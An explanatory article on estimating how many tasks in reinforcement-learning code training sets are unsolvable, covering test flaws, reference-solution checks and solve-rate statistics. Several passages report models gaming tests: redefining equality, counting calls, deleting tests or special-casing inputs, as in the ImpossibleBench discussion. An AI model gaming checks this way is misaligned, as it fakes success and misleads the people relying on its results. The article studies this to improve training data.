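# Estimating how many tasks in code training sets are unsolvable

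## What makes a coding task unsolvable rather than hard

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to train language models that write code. The model attempts a programming task, a computer runs tests on the attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. A training set holds hundreds or thousands of tasks, usually more than anyone checks by hand. In some tasks, the tests are wrong or depend on a detail missing from the task description, so even a programmer who does everything right will fail. These tasks look like difficult ones in the training logs because the model fails many times at both. Researchers have published quite different figures for the share of unsolvable tasks, and not all of the figures measure the same thing.

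### How attempts turn into reward

A coding task consists of a problem statement, hidden tests used to grade answers and, usually, a reference solution, which is a program or patch (a change to existing code) presented as correct. Papers also call the reference solution the gold patch, the golden solution or the oracle program. Dataset builders often take tasks involving real software from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. The problem statement is then an issue (a bug report or a request), and the tests are the ones that came with the project's own fix.

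*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading for SWE-Gym, a training collection of 2,438 such tasks. The model sees the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The reward is 1 if its patch makes all of the specified failing tests pass and breaks none that passed before, and 0 otherwise. A patch that passes 19 tests out of 20 gets 0, the same as an empty patch. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses the same kind of binary reward.

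Training methods sample several attempts at each task and compare them. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. It gives every attempt a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing attempt gets −0.58.

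Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the mean, so no attempt is reinforced or discouraged. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations set the advantage to zero to avoid dividing by it. *ExTra* (2026) contains a short proof that the part of the gradient that comes from rewards then vanishes. If the training uses a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model, that part of the gradient can remain. A group in which all eight attempts pass is just as uninformative, so the training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

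Under this scheme, the model learns nothing from a task that no attempt passes. The problem arises when one attempt passes by accident. If only one attempt in eight passes, it receives an advantage of +2.65 regardless of why it passed, which is more than either of the two passing attempts above received.

### The terms

Tests are *unsatisfiable* if no program can pass all of them, for example because two of them contradict each other. They are *over-strict* if some program passes them but they reject other solutions that follow the statement. A task is *flawed* if its tests reject at least one solution that follows the statement, though it may still get solved sometimes. A flawed task is *unsolvable* if a solver working only from the material it receives can pass by luck at best. A *hard* task has sound tests that a given solver rarely or never passes.

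Judging whether a fix "follows the statement" takes some common sense, because a fix can satisfy almost any statement literally and still be useless. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, imagine competent developers who know the repository and each write a correct fix from the specification, without seeing the tests or the original fix. If any of those fixes would fail the tests, the tests are over-strict. In one of their examples, from the Python web framework Django, the issue asks that a date-selection widget stop crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0". A developer could reasonably stop the crash by returning the submitted values, as the widget already does with other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

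Four small invented tasks show where the lines run.

- *Initials.* The statement asks for a function that returns a person's initials in capitals, without dots. One test expects "AL" for "Ada Lovelace". Another, left over from an older version, expects "A.L." for the same name.
- *Error message.* The statement asks for a function that reads an age from text and raises a ValueError if the number is negative. The test also checks that the error message is "age out of permitted range", wording that appears nowhere in the statement or the code.
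- *Algorithm.* The statement gives a precise problem on large graphs with a time limit, and the tests compare the output with the one right answer. The only known method that is fast enough takes an expert days to work out.
- *Weak tests.* The statement asks for a function that decides whether a bank account number is valid. All the tests use invalid numbers, so a function that always returns False passes.

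| Task | Can any program pass? | Do the tests reject a correct solution? | Can a solver pass without luck? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initials | No | Yes | No | Unsatisfiable tests; flawed and unsolvable |
| Error message | Yes | Yes | No | Over-strict tests; flawed and unsolvable |
| Algorithm | Yes | No | Yes, if able enough | Hard |
| Weak tests | Yes | No | Yes | Defective, but neither flawed nor unsolvable |

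The bank-account task is bad for training because it rewards wrong programs, but it is solvable, since any correct function passes. Real datasets contain such tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version of a benchmark of repository tasks, describes one whose tests cover only the error paths of a new cache. A read function that always returns false, paired with a write function that does nothing, passes them. The engineers discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests. They also discarded tasks whose tests check details of how the reference patch is written, and those tests can reject correct programs. A total of "bad tasks" from such a cleaning includes both kinds, so it is not a count of unsolvable tasks.

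Weak tests are also easier to expose than tests that reject correct patches. A single wrong patch that passes is enough to prove that the tests are weak. But when a patch fails, as Aggarwal and Hu point out, the failure alone doesn't show whether the patch is wrong or the tests are rejecting a correct one. Someone has to judge the patch against a problem statement written in ordinary language.

The error-message task has a real counterpart too. In a SWE-Gym task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the issue describes a bug where removing a nonexistent permission raises no error. The hidden test requires the right error and, though the issue does not give it, the exact text "No policy is associated with the given resource." The model that Zhang and colleagues used failed all eight attempts. When they added one sentence to the task statement giving the message, it passed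 seven of eight, so the programming itself was evidently not the obstacle.

Over-strict tests do not always make a task unsolvable. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models look for over-strict tests, and the tasks the models flagged included four that human annotators had rated as fine. In each, the tests fix a choice that the specification leaves open, such as the order of a list or the shape of an array. Nearly all of the top coding agents pass these four, apparently because they make the choice that the tests require. Aggarwal and Hu count the four as false alarms. Under the definitions above they are flawed, since another sensible choice would fail, but they are clearly solvable.

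The word "luck" makes the boundary between unsolvable and hard imprecise. If a test requires one of two orders and nothing in the repository favours either, a solver has to guess and passes half the time. The task is unsolvable by the definition but has a solve rate of 50%. This is also the worst case for training. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives that, with binary rewards, the GRPO signal is strongest when half the attempts pass, so the model would be pushed strongly towards whichever order the test happens to use.

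### Nested shares

Take a set of tasks in which every statement has at least one correct solution. If the tests of a task are unsatisfiable, nobody can pass, so the task is unsolvable, and the tests reject the correct solution, so it is flawed. Every unsolvable task is flawed by definition. The shares are therefore nested:

unsatisfiable ≤ unsolvable ≤ flawed

A task that asks for the largest prime number is unsatisfiable because it has no correct solution. It would not count as flawed if that label requires the tests to reject a correct solution, so tasks like this need a separate count.

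The share of tasks counted as unsolvable can vary widely with the definition. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 tasks, 10 have tests that contradict each other, another 80 require the solver to guess something it cannot know, and a further 160 have over-strict tests that an ordinary solution still often passes. Researchers could correctly report that 1%, 9% or 25% of the tasks are unsolvable, depending on whether they count only the first group, the first two or all three. A published percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which groups it includes.

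*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) draws a different line, calling a task "conflicted" when no implementation satisfies both the statement and the tests. This is a weaker condition than unsatisfiable tests, because the tests alone may be consistent. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains deliberately broken tasks of both kinds. Its "one-off" version changes a single expected value, so that a test might require f(2) to equal 5 where the statement implies 4. A program can return 5, but only by violating the statement. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so that f(2) must equal both 4 and 5.

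Even then, a program can pass by using tricks. Zhong and colleagues saw models write code that counts how often a function has run and returns a different value each time, or that redefines the equality operator so that every comparison succeeds. "No program can pass" has to exclude such tricks, or hardly any tests would be unsatisfiable.

A conflicted task whose statement has a correct solution is always flawed. It is normally unsolvable too, because a solver that cannot see the tests has no reason to violate the statement in the exact way they require. A task can also be unsolvable without being conflicted. In the invented error-message task, a program that raises the ValueError with the right wording satisfies both the statement and the tests, but the solver has no way to find that wording. A count of conflicted tasks would miss this one. Biyani and Dvijotham acknowledge the same limit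 in their own tool, saying that "inconclusive" is the correct verdict when the description does not determine the tested behaviour.

### Two meanings of "pass rate"

The *solve rate* of a task is the share of a solver's attempts that pass all its tests. Many papers, including Zhang and colleagues', call this the pass rate, and *The Verification Horizon* uses both terms for it. But "pass rate" can also mean the share of tests that one attempt passes. If the initials task has ten tests and two of them contradict each other, a careful attempt passes nine. After eight careful attempts, the share of tests passed is 90% and the solve rate is 0%, so someone who reads "pass rate 90%" in a table would think the task is easy.

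The reward rule also affects what the model learns from an unsolvable task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) mostly uses the all-or-nothing reward but also defines a variant that gives 3.0 times the share of tests passed. With this variant, careful attempts that pass 90% of the tests get 2.7 each, and sloppier ones get less. Rewards within a group of attempts can therefore differ, so the task can produce a training signal even though no attempt can solve it. The claim that never-solved tasks are harmless applies only to the all-or-nothing rule.

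(A further use, in *ImpossibleBench*, is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model passes. That one describes a model and a whole benchmark.)

### Solve rates depend on the solver

A solve rate depends on both the task and the solver, including the solver's tools, time limit and number of attempts. The graph problem might have a solve rate of zero for a small model and 90% for a much stronger one next year, even if the task stays the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a task's difficulty as relative to their model and its sampling budget.

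Solvability should not change in this way, because it depends on what any solver, however able, could do with the material the task provides. A better programmer is no better at guessing an arbitrary error message. Adding the missing sentence, as in the moto task, or letting the solver read the tests makes an unsolvable task solvable, because either one changes the material. What a model remembers from training is not part of that material. A model that saw the moto repository during its earlier training might reproduce the message word for word, which would raise its solve rate, but the task statement would still be incomplete.

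### Why the share matters

Unsolvable tasks waste computation. In one training set of 512 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, all attempts failed in 20.7% of the groups, though that includes hard tasks, and the researchers had fixed the share of never-solved tasks at 15%. Sampling more attempts does not help. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the expected number of attempts needed to get both a pass and a failure at about 10 when the solve rate is 10%. At 1% it would be about 100, and if the tests are unsatisfiable, no number of attempts is enough. Unsolvable tasks also distort difficulty labels, since ranking tasks by solve rate puts them among the hardest. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the never-solved tasks in that set had tests that reject correct fixes. More worryingly, if no honest attempt can pass, the only attempts rewarded are lucky ones and ones that game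 the tests, for instance by deleting them or special-casing their inputs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would a real solution. Milder cases occur without any cheating. In another moto task, the tests cover a second function that the issue never mentions. Of 40 training attempts, 30 did what the issue asked and received no reward, and the only rewarded attempt had also changed the second function.

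## What it shows when the reference solution passes or fails

The simplest check on a task is to run its reference solution against the hidden tests. This requires executing the code, but no language model or human judgement. For tasks from software repositories, the tests that define the task should usually fail on the code before the fix and pass once the gold patch is applied. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Arctic-SWE*, a study of how to train coding agents, that every existing dataset of this kind applies this check. For programming-contest problems, dataset builders can often check more than one solution, because contest websites hold many solutions to the same problem.

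### What a pass proves

If the reference solution passes the tests, they can be satisfied. So if 3% of the reference solutions in a dataset fail, at most 3% of its tasks have unsatisfiable tests.

There is no such ceiling for unsolvable tasks. The moto task described earlier, where the hidden test demands an error message that the issue never gives, gets through the check easily because the gold patch contains that message. This is probably common in repository data. As Liu and colleagues point out, whoever writes the tests for a proposed change already has the fix in hand, so tests and patch can easily share a detail that nobody else could know. In principle, every reference in a dataset could pass while every task was unsolvable. (When Liu and colleagues had a language model judge the tasks that survived their own reference check, it rejected more than half, for various defects.)

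A reference solution can also pass tests that contradict the problem statement. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to revise their code over several turns, deliberately swapped the expected outputs of two inputs in some tests. One task asks whether a number is prime, and the altered tests expected True for 0 and False for 2. A model that saw these results rewrote its program to treat 0 as prime and 2 as not prime. If a dataset supplied that program as the reference, it would pass the altered tests, and the check would miss the error.

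In some datasets, the reference solution passes automatically. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, built the contest dataset HardTests by generating inputs and running existing solutions on them to get the expected outputs. Any solution used this way will pass, at least if it always prints the same output for the same input, and if a bug makes that output wrong, the tests will require the wrong output. To guard against this, He and colleagues run up to eight human-written programs per problem and accept the outputs only if two programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs, although two programs with the same mistake would still agree.

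Another way to guarantee a pass is to delete the tests that the reference fails. AceCoder, a method that He and colleagues use for comparison, has one language model write 20 tests for a problem and another write a solution. It then discards every test that the solution fails, on the assumption that the test is wrong. He and colleagues ran the surviving tests on 50 sample solutions to each of 165 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder. The tests rejected only 2.6% of the correct programs but accepted 32.5% of the wrong ones. Deleting tests this way removes unfair ones, but it also removes good ones when the solution is wrong.

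### Why a reference fails

A failure is harder to interpret than a pass, because the fault may lie in the tests, the reference solution, or the environment they run in.

Wrong references are a particular problem with contest data, because dataset builders collect the programs from the web. He and colleagues rate the reliability of accepted AtCoder submissions as high and that of tutorials from the Chinese site Luogu as medium, since some tutorials lack complete code that can run. For TACO, a dataset of about 25,000 contest problems, they rate programs that pass TACO's own tests as medium, because the tests accept some wrong programs. They rate programs that fail as low but don't dismiss them entirely, because the tests also reject some correct ones.

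Faults in the environment can make a correct solution fail. Some AtCoder submissions use the site's own code library, so a correct program may fail on a machine that doesn't have it. Chen and colleagues stop each test after four seconds and give each processor core 4 GB of memory. A correct program could exceed those limits even if it ran without trouble on the original site. Repository tasks may need a network connection. Liu and colleagues block internet access when they evaluate agents on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, so that an agent can't download the fix. The gold patch has to run under the same restriction, which made a few tasks impossible to grade.

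When the environment is broken, the model gets no reward for a correct solution, just as when the tests are wrong. But the fault is in one laboratory's setup, and another laboratory could use the same task without trouble. The number of reference solutions that fail therefore depends on both the dataset and the setup used to run it.

### How much several references help

Suppose that 10% of tasks have broken tests that reject everything, and that each reference has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and always fails if it is. Out of 1,000 tasks, the 100 with broken tests all fail their references, and so do 90 of the other 900, because their references are wrong. Broken tests therefore account for 100 of the 190 failures, so after one failure the chance that the tests are broken is only 53%. Reporting the failure rate as the share of broken tasks would give 19% instead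 of the correct 10%.

Now give every task three references and look at the tasks where all three fail. The 100 broken tasks are still there, but among the 900 sound tasks we would expect three wrong references in only 0.9 of them. The chance that the tests are broken is now 99%. In general, if *b* is the share of tasks with broken tests, *w* the chance that a reference is wrong and *k* the number of references, all of which fail, then

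chance of broken tests = b / (b + (1 − b) × wᵏ)

When a reference solution fails, the chance that the task's tests are broken depends heavily on how common broken tests are overall. If only 1% of tasks have them, the chance is 9% after one failing reference solution and 91% after three.

The assumption that wrong references always fail is optimistic. He et al. state that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, an older dataset, are wrong. When tests are this weak, fewer wrong references fail, so a failure is stronger evidence of a problem with the tests or the environment, and a pass is even weaker evidence that the reference is right.

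### When references fail together

The calculation with three references assumes that they fail independently, but in real data their failures often share a cause, such as a missing checker. Many contest problems accept more than one output, for example a list in any order, so their tests need a checker, a small program that decides whether an answer is acceptable. He et al. found that 25.4% of the problems in their dataset need one. TACO doesn't provide any checkers.

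Their example is an AtCoder problem that asks for one number divided by another and allows an error of up to 0.001. A language model wrote a correct program that prints the result to ten decimal places. It passed all the official tests but failed TACO's, which compare the output with a stored answer as text. Suppose a task has three reference solutions that all print "0.3333333333", and the stored answer is "0.333". All three would fail, and the formula above would give a 99% probability that the tests reject everything. But a program that prints three decimals would pass. The tests are over-strict, and adding a checker would repair them.

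A fault in the environment, such as a missing library, can also make all the references fail at once. Suppose this happens in 5% of the tasks with sound tests in the earlier example. The table shows the chance that the tests are broken, given that all the references fail.

| Number of failing references | Independent errors only | With a shared cause in 5% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 43% |
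| 2 | 92% | 65% |
| 3 | 99% | 69% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 69% |

When a shared fault can make all the references fail, the chance that the tests are broken never rises above 69%, however many references fail. Out of every 1,000 tasks, 100 have broken tests and 45 have the shared fault, and running another program of the same sort doesn't help tell them apart. Running the references on a different machine might, as might reading what they print.

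Even if reference solutions fail without a shared cause, their failures don't prove that the tests are unsatisfiable, because an untried program might pass. Proving that requires finding a contradiction in the tests themselves.

### Counts from contest problems

He et al. collected 47,136 problems, 68% of which had at least one reference solution. They dropped problems that had no reference solution or didn't use standard input and output, which left about 32,500. They report that 6.62% of these, or roughly 2,150 problems, had only incorrect reference solutions.

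This figure shows how often the references were inadequate for making tests, not what share of tasks are unsolvable. HardTests had no tests of its own at this stage, because the references were needed to make them. A problem in this group may still be sound, with a clear statement and fair official tests on the original site.

The result suggests that errors in references tend to occur together on the same problem. If every problem had three references, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong for 0.1% of problems. The reported share is more than 60 times higher. Problems with only one reference must account for some of the difference, but shared origins probably matter too, since all of a problem's references might come from the same low-quality source.

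Another 5.85% of the 32,500 problems dropped out because none of their outputs met the requirement that references agree. Some of those references may be wrong, but GPT-4o wrote the checkers that compare the outputs, and a faulty checker would make correct programs appear to disagree. The method produced no valid inputs for another 3.72%, and 81.9% of the problems got tests. Most of the other 18% lack tests because the references or the generation process failed, so it would be wrong to call them broken problems.

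Chen and colleagues used the reference check to filter training data, after finding in early experiments that reinforcement learning was very sensitive to noise in TACO. They started from a version of TACO that others had already verified, then removed problems with very short descriptions, links to images or fewer than eight tests. They converted the rest to standard input and output, ran up to 16 randomly chosen reference solutions for each problem, and kept the problem if at least one solution passed all the tests. This left 6,103 problems, 5,853 for training and 250 for evaluation. Their account of the cleaning gives no separate count for the reference check, so the share of problems that failed it is unknown.

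If each reference solution is wrong 10% of the time and errors are independent, keeping a task if any of 16 references passes will almost never discard a sound task. Requiring all 16 to pass would discard 81% of sound tasks.

But the lenient rule also keeps most tasks whose tests are too strict. Suppose a task's tests accept only one in ten correct programs because they require an output format that most people don't use. A single correct reference would expose the problem nine times out of ten. With 16 correct references, there is about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) that at least one passes and the task stays in the training set. A model that attempts the task will usually get no reward for a correct program. Recording how many references passed would be far more informative than recording whether any did, and it takes no extra runs if all 16 have run anyway.

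Even 16 references can all fail for the same reason. They all ran on the same server with the same four-second limit and depended on the same conversion of the tests to standard input and output. A mistake in that conversion could make every reference fail on a problem that was fine in its original form.

### Counts from repository tasks

Liu and colleagues ran the two-part check on 21,099 tasks from three published datasets (R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE) and rejected 3,238, or 15.3%. They summarize these as tasks where the tests and the gold patch disagree or the code can't run, but a more detailed breakdown in an appendix gives a different impression.

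| Dataset | Tasks checked | No container image | Could not be measured | Failed validation | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 3,606 | 0 | 69 | 22 | 2.5% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 6,584 | 0 | 317 | 959 | 19.4% |
| Scale-SWE | 10,909 | 310 | 197 | 1,364 | 17.2% |
| All three | 21,099 | 310 | 583 | 2,345 | 15.3% |

The "could not be measured" column includes tasks whose gold patch fails its own tests, along with crashed sandboxes and test suites that didn't start. Liu and colleagues treat all of these as failures to measure and draw no conclusion about task quality. The column contains 583 tasks, or 2.8% of the total, so the gold patch failed on at most that many. The column's share was 4.8% for SWE-rebench V2 and just under 2% for each of the other datasets.

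Liu and colleagues do consider the largest group, the 2,345 tasks that failed validation, defective. Validation checks only that the tests fail on the unfixed code and pass with the gold patch. If gold-patch failures are counted elsewhere, the tasks in this group failed mainly because their tests didn't fail on the unfixed code. An agent could then get the reward for doing nothing, which makes such a task useless for training but trivial to solve. If this reading is right, most of the 15.3% has no bearing on how many tasks are unsolvable.

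These figures put an upper limit on the share of tasks with unsatisfiable tests. Adding the 310 tasks without a container image to the 583 gives 893 tasks, or 4.2%, for which the gold patch is unconfirmed. The true share with unsatisfiable tests is probably much lower, because the builders of these datasets ran the same kind of check before publishing them. If a gold patch passed then and fails now, most likely either the environment has changed or the tests give inconsistent results.

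Liu and colleagues have some direct evidence of erratic results. They later reran the check on 5,351 tasks that had passed it, all with tests that the language model had judged too weak, before trying to improve those tests. This time 136 (2.5%) failed, although the tests and the gold patch hadn't changed. When they retried a sample of the failures with fewer jobs running at once, about one in five passed, so an overloaded machine explains at least some of the failures.

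Of these 136 failures, 127 came from Scale-SWE. That is 4.0% of the Scale-SWE tasks in the rerun, compared with 0.4% for the other two datasets combined. The 4.0% is also more than twice the share of Scale-SWE tasks that could not be measured in the first place (1.8%), though the two groups aren't strictly comparable because the rerun covered only tasks with weak tests. Still, with this much noise, a single failed run is poor evidence against a Scale-SWE task, and it would make sense to repeat the check before discarding any tasks.

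### Counting how many correct programs pass

The reference check gives a yes or no for each task. With many programs already known to be correct, one can measure the share that the tests accept, which He and colleagues call recall. They measured it for the tests in TACO, HardTests and CodeContests, another contest dataset. The programs came from three language models, which made ten attempts each at 1,253 problems, and from human submissions to the site Codeforces, ten for each of 800 problems. They used AtCoder's official tests and Codeforces' own verdicts to decide which programs were correct.

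| Source of the correct programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 79.0% | 86.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.9% | 89.6% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 89.0% | 96.5% |
| People | 80.8% | 86.3% | 93.0% |

The model rows may make the tests look worse than they are. He et al. submitted 5% of the models' programs to Codeforces where the three datasets gave the same results and 50% where they conflicted. The conflicts include the cases where only some of the datasets' tests reject a correct program, so the calculation overstates how often tests do this unless it corrects for the heavier sampling. The human submissions already had official verdicts, so the last row should be more reliable. All the figures are plain averages over four levels of difficulty, so the hardest problems get a quarter of the weight however few correct programs there were.

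In the last row, TACO's tests reject 19% of correct programs, but the share of unsolvable tasks may differ. Perhaps 19% of the tasks reject every correct program and the rest reject none, or perhaps every task is flawed and rejects 19% of correct programs, so a good solver still passes four times out of five. If each task counts equally, at least 19% of the tasks must be flawed, and at most 19% can reject every correct program in the sample. A narrower estimate would require the recall of each task separately.

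Small differences in recall are difficult to interpret. HardTests compares its full test suites with a reduced version that contains only the small inputs a language model wrote directly. The full suites add large inputs and inputs designed to break slow or careless programs. They are much better at catching wrong programs. Among the GPT-4o programs that pass, the share that are correct rises from 81% to 93%. But the full suites also reject slightly more of the programs that count as correct. The paper reports a loss in recall of at most 1%, though its averages show losses of 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

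A drop of a point or so could mean that some of the added tests are unfair, perhaps because an input breaks the rules of the problem or a time limit is too tight. It could also mean that the added tests correctly exposed bugs that the official tests missed. He and colleagues treat the official verdict as the truth, so they count every such case as an error in the new tests. Running the rejected programs again would show which failures come from timing. For the others, someone would have to work out the right answer to the disputed input by hand or with a brute-force program.

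## What it shows when no model ever solves a task

If a model passes a task without cheating, that is better evidence that the task is solvable than a passing reference solution, because the model has to work without seeing the fix. A model's failure is much weaker evidence that the task is unsolvable, since the task may only be hard, or the model may have failed by chance.

### How often a solvable task stays unsolved

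Suppose a model has a solve rate of *p* on a task and makes *n* independent attempts. Then

chance of no pass = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a solve rate of 10%, all of eight attempts fail 43% of the time.

| Solve rate | No pass in 8 attempts | No pass in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | almost never |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 73% |

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, warns against treating problems with no pass in eight attempts as truly unsolved. A model with a 5% solve rate fails all of its first eight attempts about two times in three, yet it has a 99.9998% chance of passing at least once in 256 attempts.

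The same formula gives an upper bound on the solve rate after a run of failures. The 95% bound is the highest solve rate at which *n* failures in a row would happen 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or very roughly 3/n. It is about 31% for eight attempts, 17% for 16, 4.6% for 64 and 1.2% for 256. The bound never reaches zero, and it applies only to the model that made the attempts.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small model eight times on each of 128 repository tasks. The model never solved 83 of them, although on every task the reference patch passed and an empty patch failed. Two modified versions of the agent made a combined eight more runs on each of the 83 tasks and solved seven, with 10 passes in 664 runs. Nguyen doesn't attribute these passes to the modifications, since rarely solved tasks would be expected to pass occasionally anyway,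 and notes that "never" describes the runs that were made.

If all 83 tasks had a solve rate of 10%, those 664 runs would have produced about 66 passes. They produced only 10, so most of the tasks must have solve rates well below 10% for this model. But the model succeeds in only about one run in five overall, so many of the 83 could be too hard for it rather than unsolvable.

### From a run of failures to a probability

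The probability that a never-solved task is unsolvable also depends on how hard the other tasks in the dataset are. For example, a dataset of 1,000 tasks might contain 100 unsolvable tasks that never pass, 100 hard tasks with a solve rate of 5%, and 800 tasks with a solve rate of 50%.

After eight attempts at each task, we expect no pass on the 100 unsolvable tasks, 66 of the hard ones and three of the others. The probability that a never-solved task is unsolvable is therefore 100/169, or about 59%. After 64 attempts, only about four hard tasks remain unsolved along with the unsolvable ones, and the probability rises to about 96%.

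If the hard tasks have a solve rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, 73 of them are still unsolved after 64 attempts, and the probability that an unsolved task is unsolvable falls from 96% to about 58%. We observe 64 failures in a row in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the solve rate we assumed for the hard tasks. Getting back to 96% would take about 655 attempts per task. As with failing references, the starting share of unsolvable tasks matters too. With 10 unsolvable tasks instead of 100, and hard tasks at 5%, the probability after 64 attempts is 73%.

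We can't learn how hard the other hard tasks are from more attempts at one task, though fitting the solve counts of the whole set may help. Some sound tasks do have solve rates this close to zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started from coding tasks that a model had never passed in a fixed number of attempts. It first rewarded the model for the share of tests passed, then switched to rewarding it only for passing all of them. For about 450 training steps, the model fully passed less than 1% of the time. By the end of training, the chance of at least one pass in a batch of attempts had risen by nearly 100 percentage points. Filtering out never-solved tasks at the start would have removed the tasks from which the model learned most.

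### What a panel of models adds

*Magistral* (2025) describes using a stronger model to avoid losing hard tasks when filtering training problems. An older model first graded the problems, and a new 24-billion-parameter model was trained on the ones that survived. The new model then graded the entire original set again. The paper argues that filtering with the older model alone would have discarded many difficult problems as unsolvable.

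Models of similar strength can also do well on different tasks. On the roughly 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work in unfamiliar code, the scores of the two leading models correlate at only 0.42. They differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Someone who tested only one of these models could therefore reach quite different conclusions about which tasks are nearly impossible than someone who tested only the other.

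If five models make eight attempts each, the 40 attempts are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same public code and text and can misread a task statement in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, especially when they share a developer or base architecture. It also finds that more accurate models have more highly correlated errors, which is a problem because those are the models one would want on a panel.

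*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' forecasts on 568 questions outside coding and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 figure may not apply to programming, but it shows how little a second or third model's result can add to the first.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 hard tasks in the example above contain something that no model on the panel can handle. However many attempts the panel makes, those 20 tasks stay in the never-solved group with the 100 unsolvable ones, so the probability that a never-solved task is unsolvable can't rise above 83%. If 50 of the hard tasks are like this, the limit is 67%.

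Models can also fail together because they run under the same conditions, such as a time limit. In Nguyen's experiments, the limit stopped 12.6% of a larger model's runs on one set of tasks, but only 0.3% of the small model's runs on the workstation used for most of its experiments. A slow model could therefore fail a long task on every attempt because it runs out of time.

A 0% solve rate is even less informative when the infrastructure is broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks from a benchmark of command-line work, both with a solve rate of 0%. On one, agents failed all 33 attempts, typically after long efforts, although the reference solution passed. On the other, all 18 attempts crashed before any substantive work began. Those crashes provide no evidence about the task's difficulty, and more attempts on the same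 setup wouldn't either.

### Looking at how the attempts fail

Reading the failed attempts can help distinguish between explanations that counting the failures can't. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for task writers, recommends running trials in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. One warning sign is several agents arriving at the same wrong answer. The *Magistral* developers removed problems where most of the model's answers agreed with each other but not with the supplied answer, because the supplied answer was then more likely to be wrong. This rule can remove a sound problem if something in it leads the model to the same mistake every time.

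Similar scores across models can be a clue too, though an ambiguous one. On the hardest task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which is to add a new export format to a compiler, all seven models score between 2.3% and 2.7%. They evidently all get stuck at about the same place, which could be a difficult piece of engineering or an unstated requirement.

A direct way to find out whether an unsolved task is unsolvable or merely hard is to change the task and run it again. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a task that no earlier combination of model and agent software had solved. After the engineers added a missing requirement to the instructions, all five systems they tested solved it. Those few attempts explained the earlier failures better than hundreds more on the original wording would have. The experiment is less conclusive if the added sentence also gives away a difficult step, because that would help models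 solve a merely hard task too.

### Synthetic tasks in X-Coder

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used strong models to estimate how many of its own tasks might be unsolvable. Language models wrote these contest-style tasks, the solutions and the test inputs. There were no official answers, so the expected output for each test was whatever most candidate solutions printed.

| Model | Tasks in the lowest band (under 20% of tests passed) | Tasks with all tests passed |
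|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 13.12% | 23.66% |
| Qwen3-Max | 11.06% | 23.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.57% | 28.18% |
| GPT-5-High | 3.07% | 66.98% |

The lowest band shrinks as the solver gets stronger, so most of R1-0528's worst failures were due to R1-0528, not the tasks. The bands measure tests passed by one solution, not solve rates, so 3.07% isn't the share of tasks that GPT-5-High can't solve. When a solution must pass every test, GPT-5-High's solution failed on 33% of the tasks, and the table doesn't show how many of these it would solve with more attempts.

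(The comparison between models is also a little uncertain. Wu and colleagues describe the results as single tries, but the R1-0528 figures are identical to those they give elsewhere for the best of several candidate solutions. If so, the true gap between R1-0528 and GPT-5-High is even wider.)

The 3.07% also leaves out the tasks on which GPT-5 passed no tests at all. Wu and colleagues had already removed these, about 36.9% of the total, and the table covers the rest. Together, the two groups make up about 39% of the original tasks (36.9% plus 3.07% of the remaining 63.1%). The same work could therefore give a figure of 3% or 39% for "potentially unsolvable" tasks, depending on whether the removed tasks are counted.

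Wu and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that if such a capable model fails completely, the task is probably ambiguous or underspecified. That is plausible when the model passes no tests at all, since even a poor program usually passes a few, but the tests themselves may be at fault.

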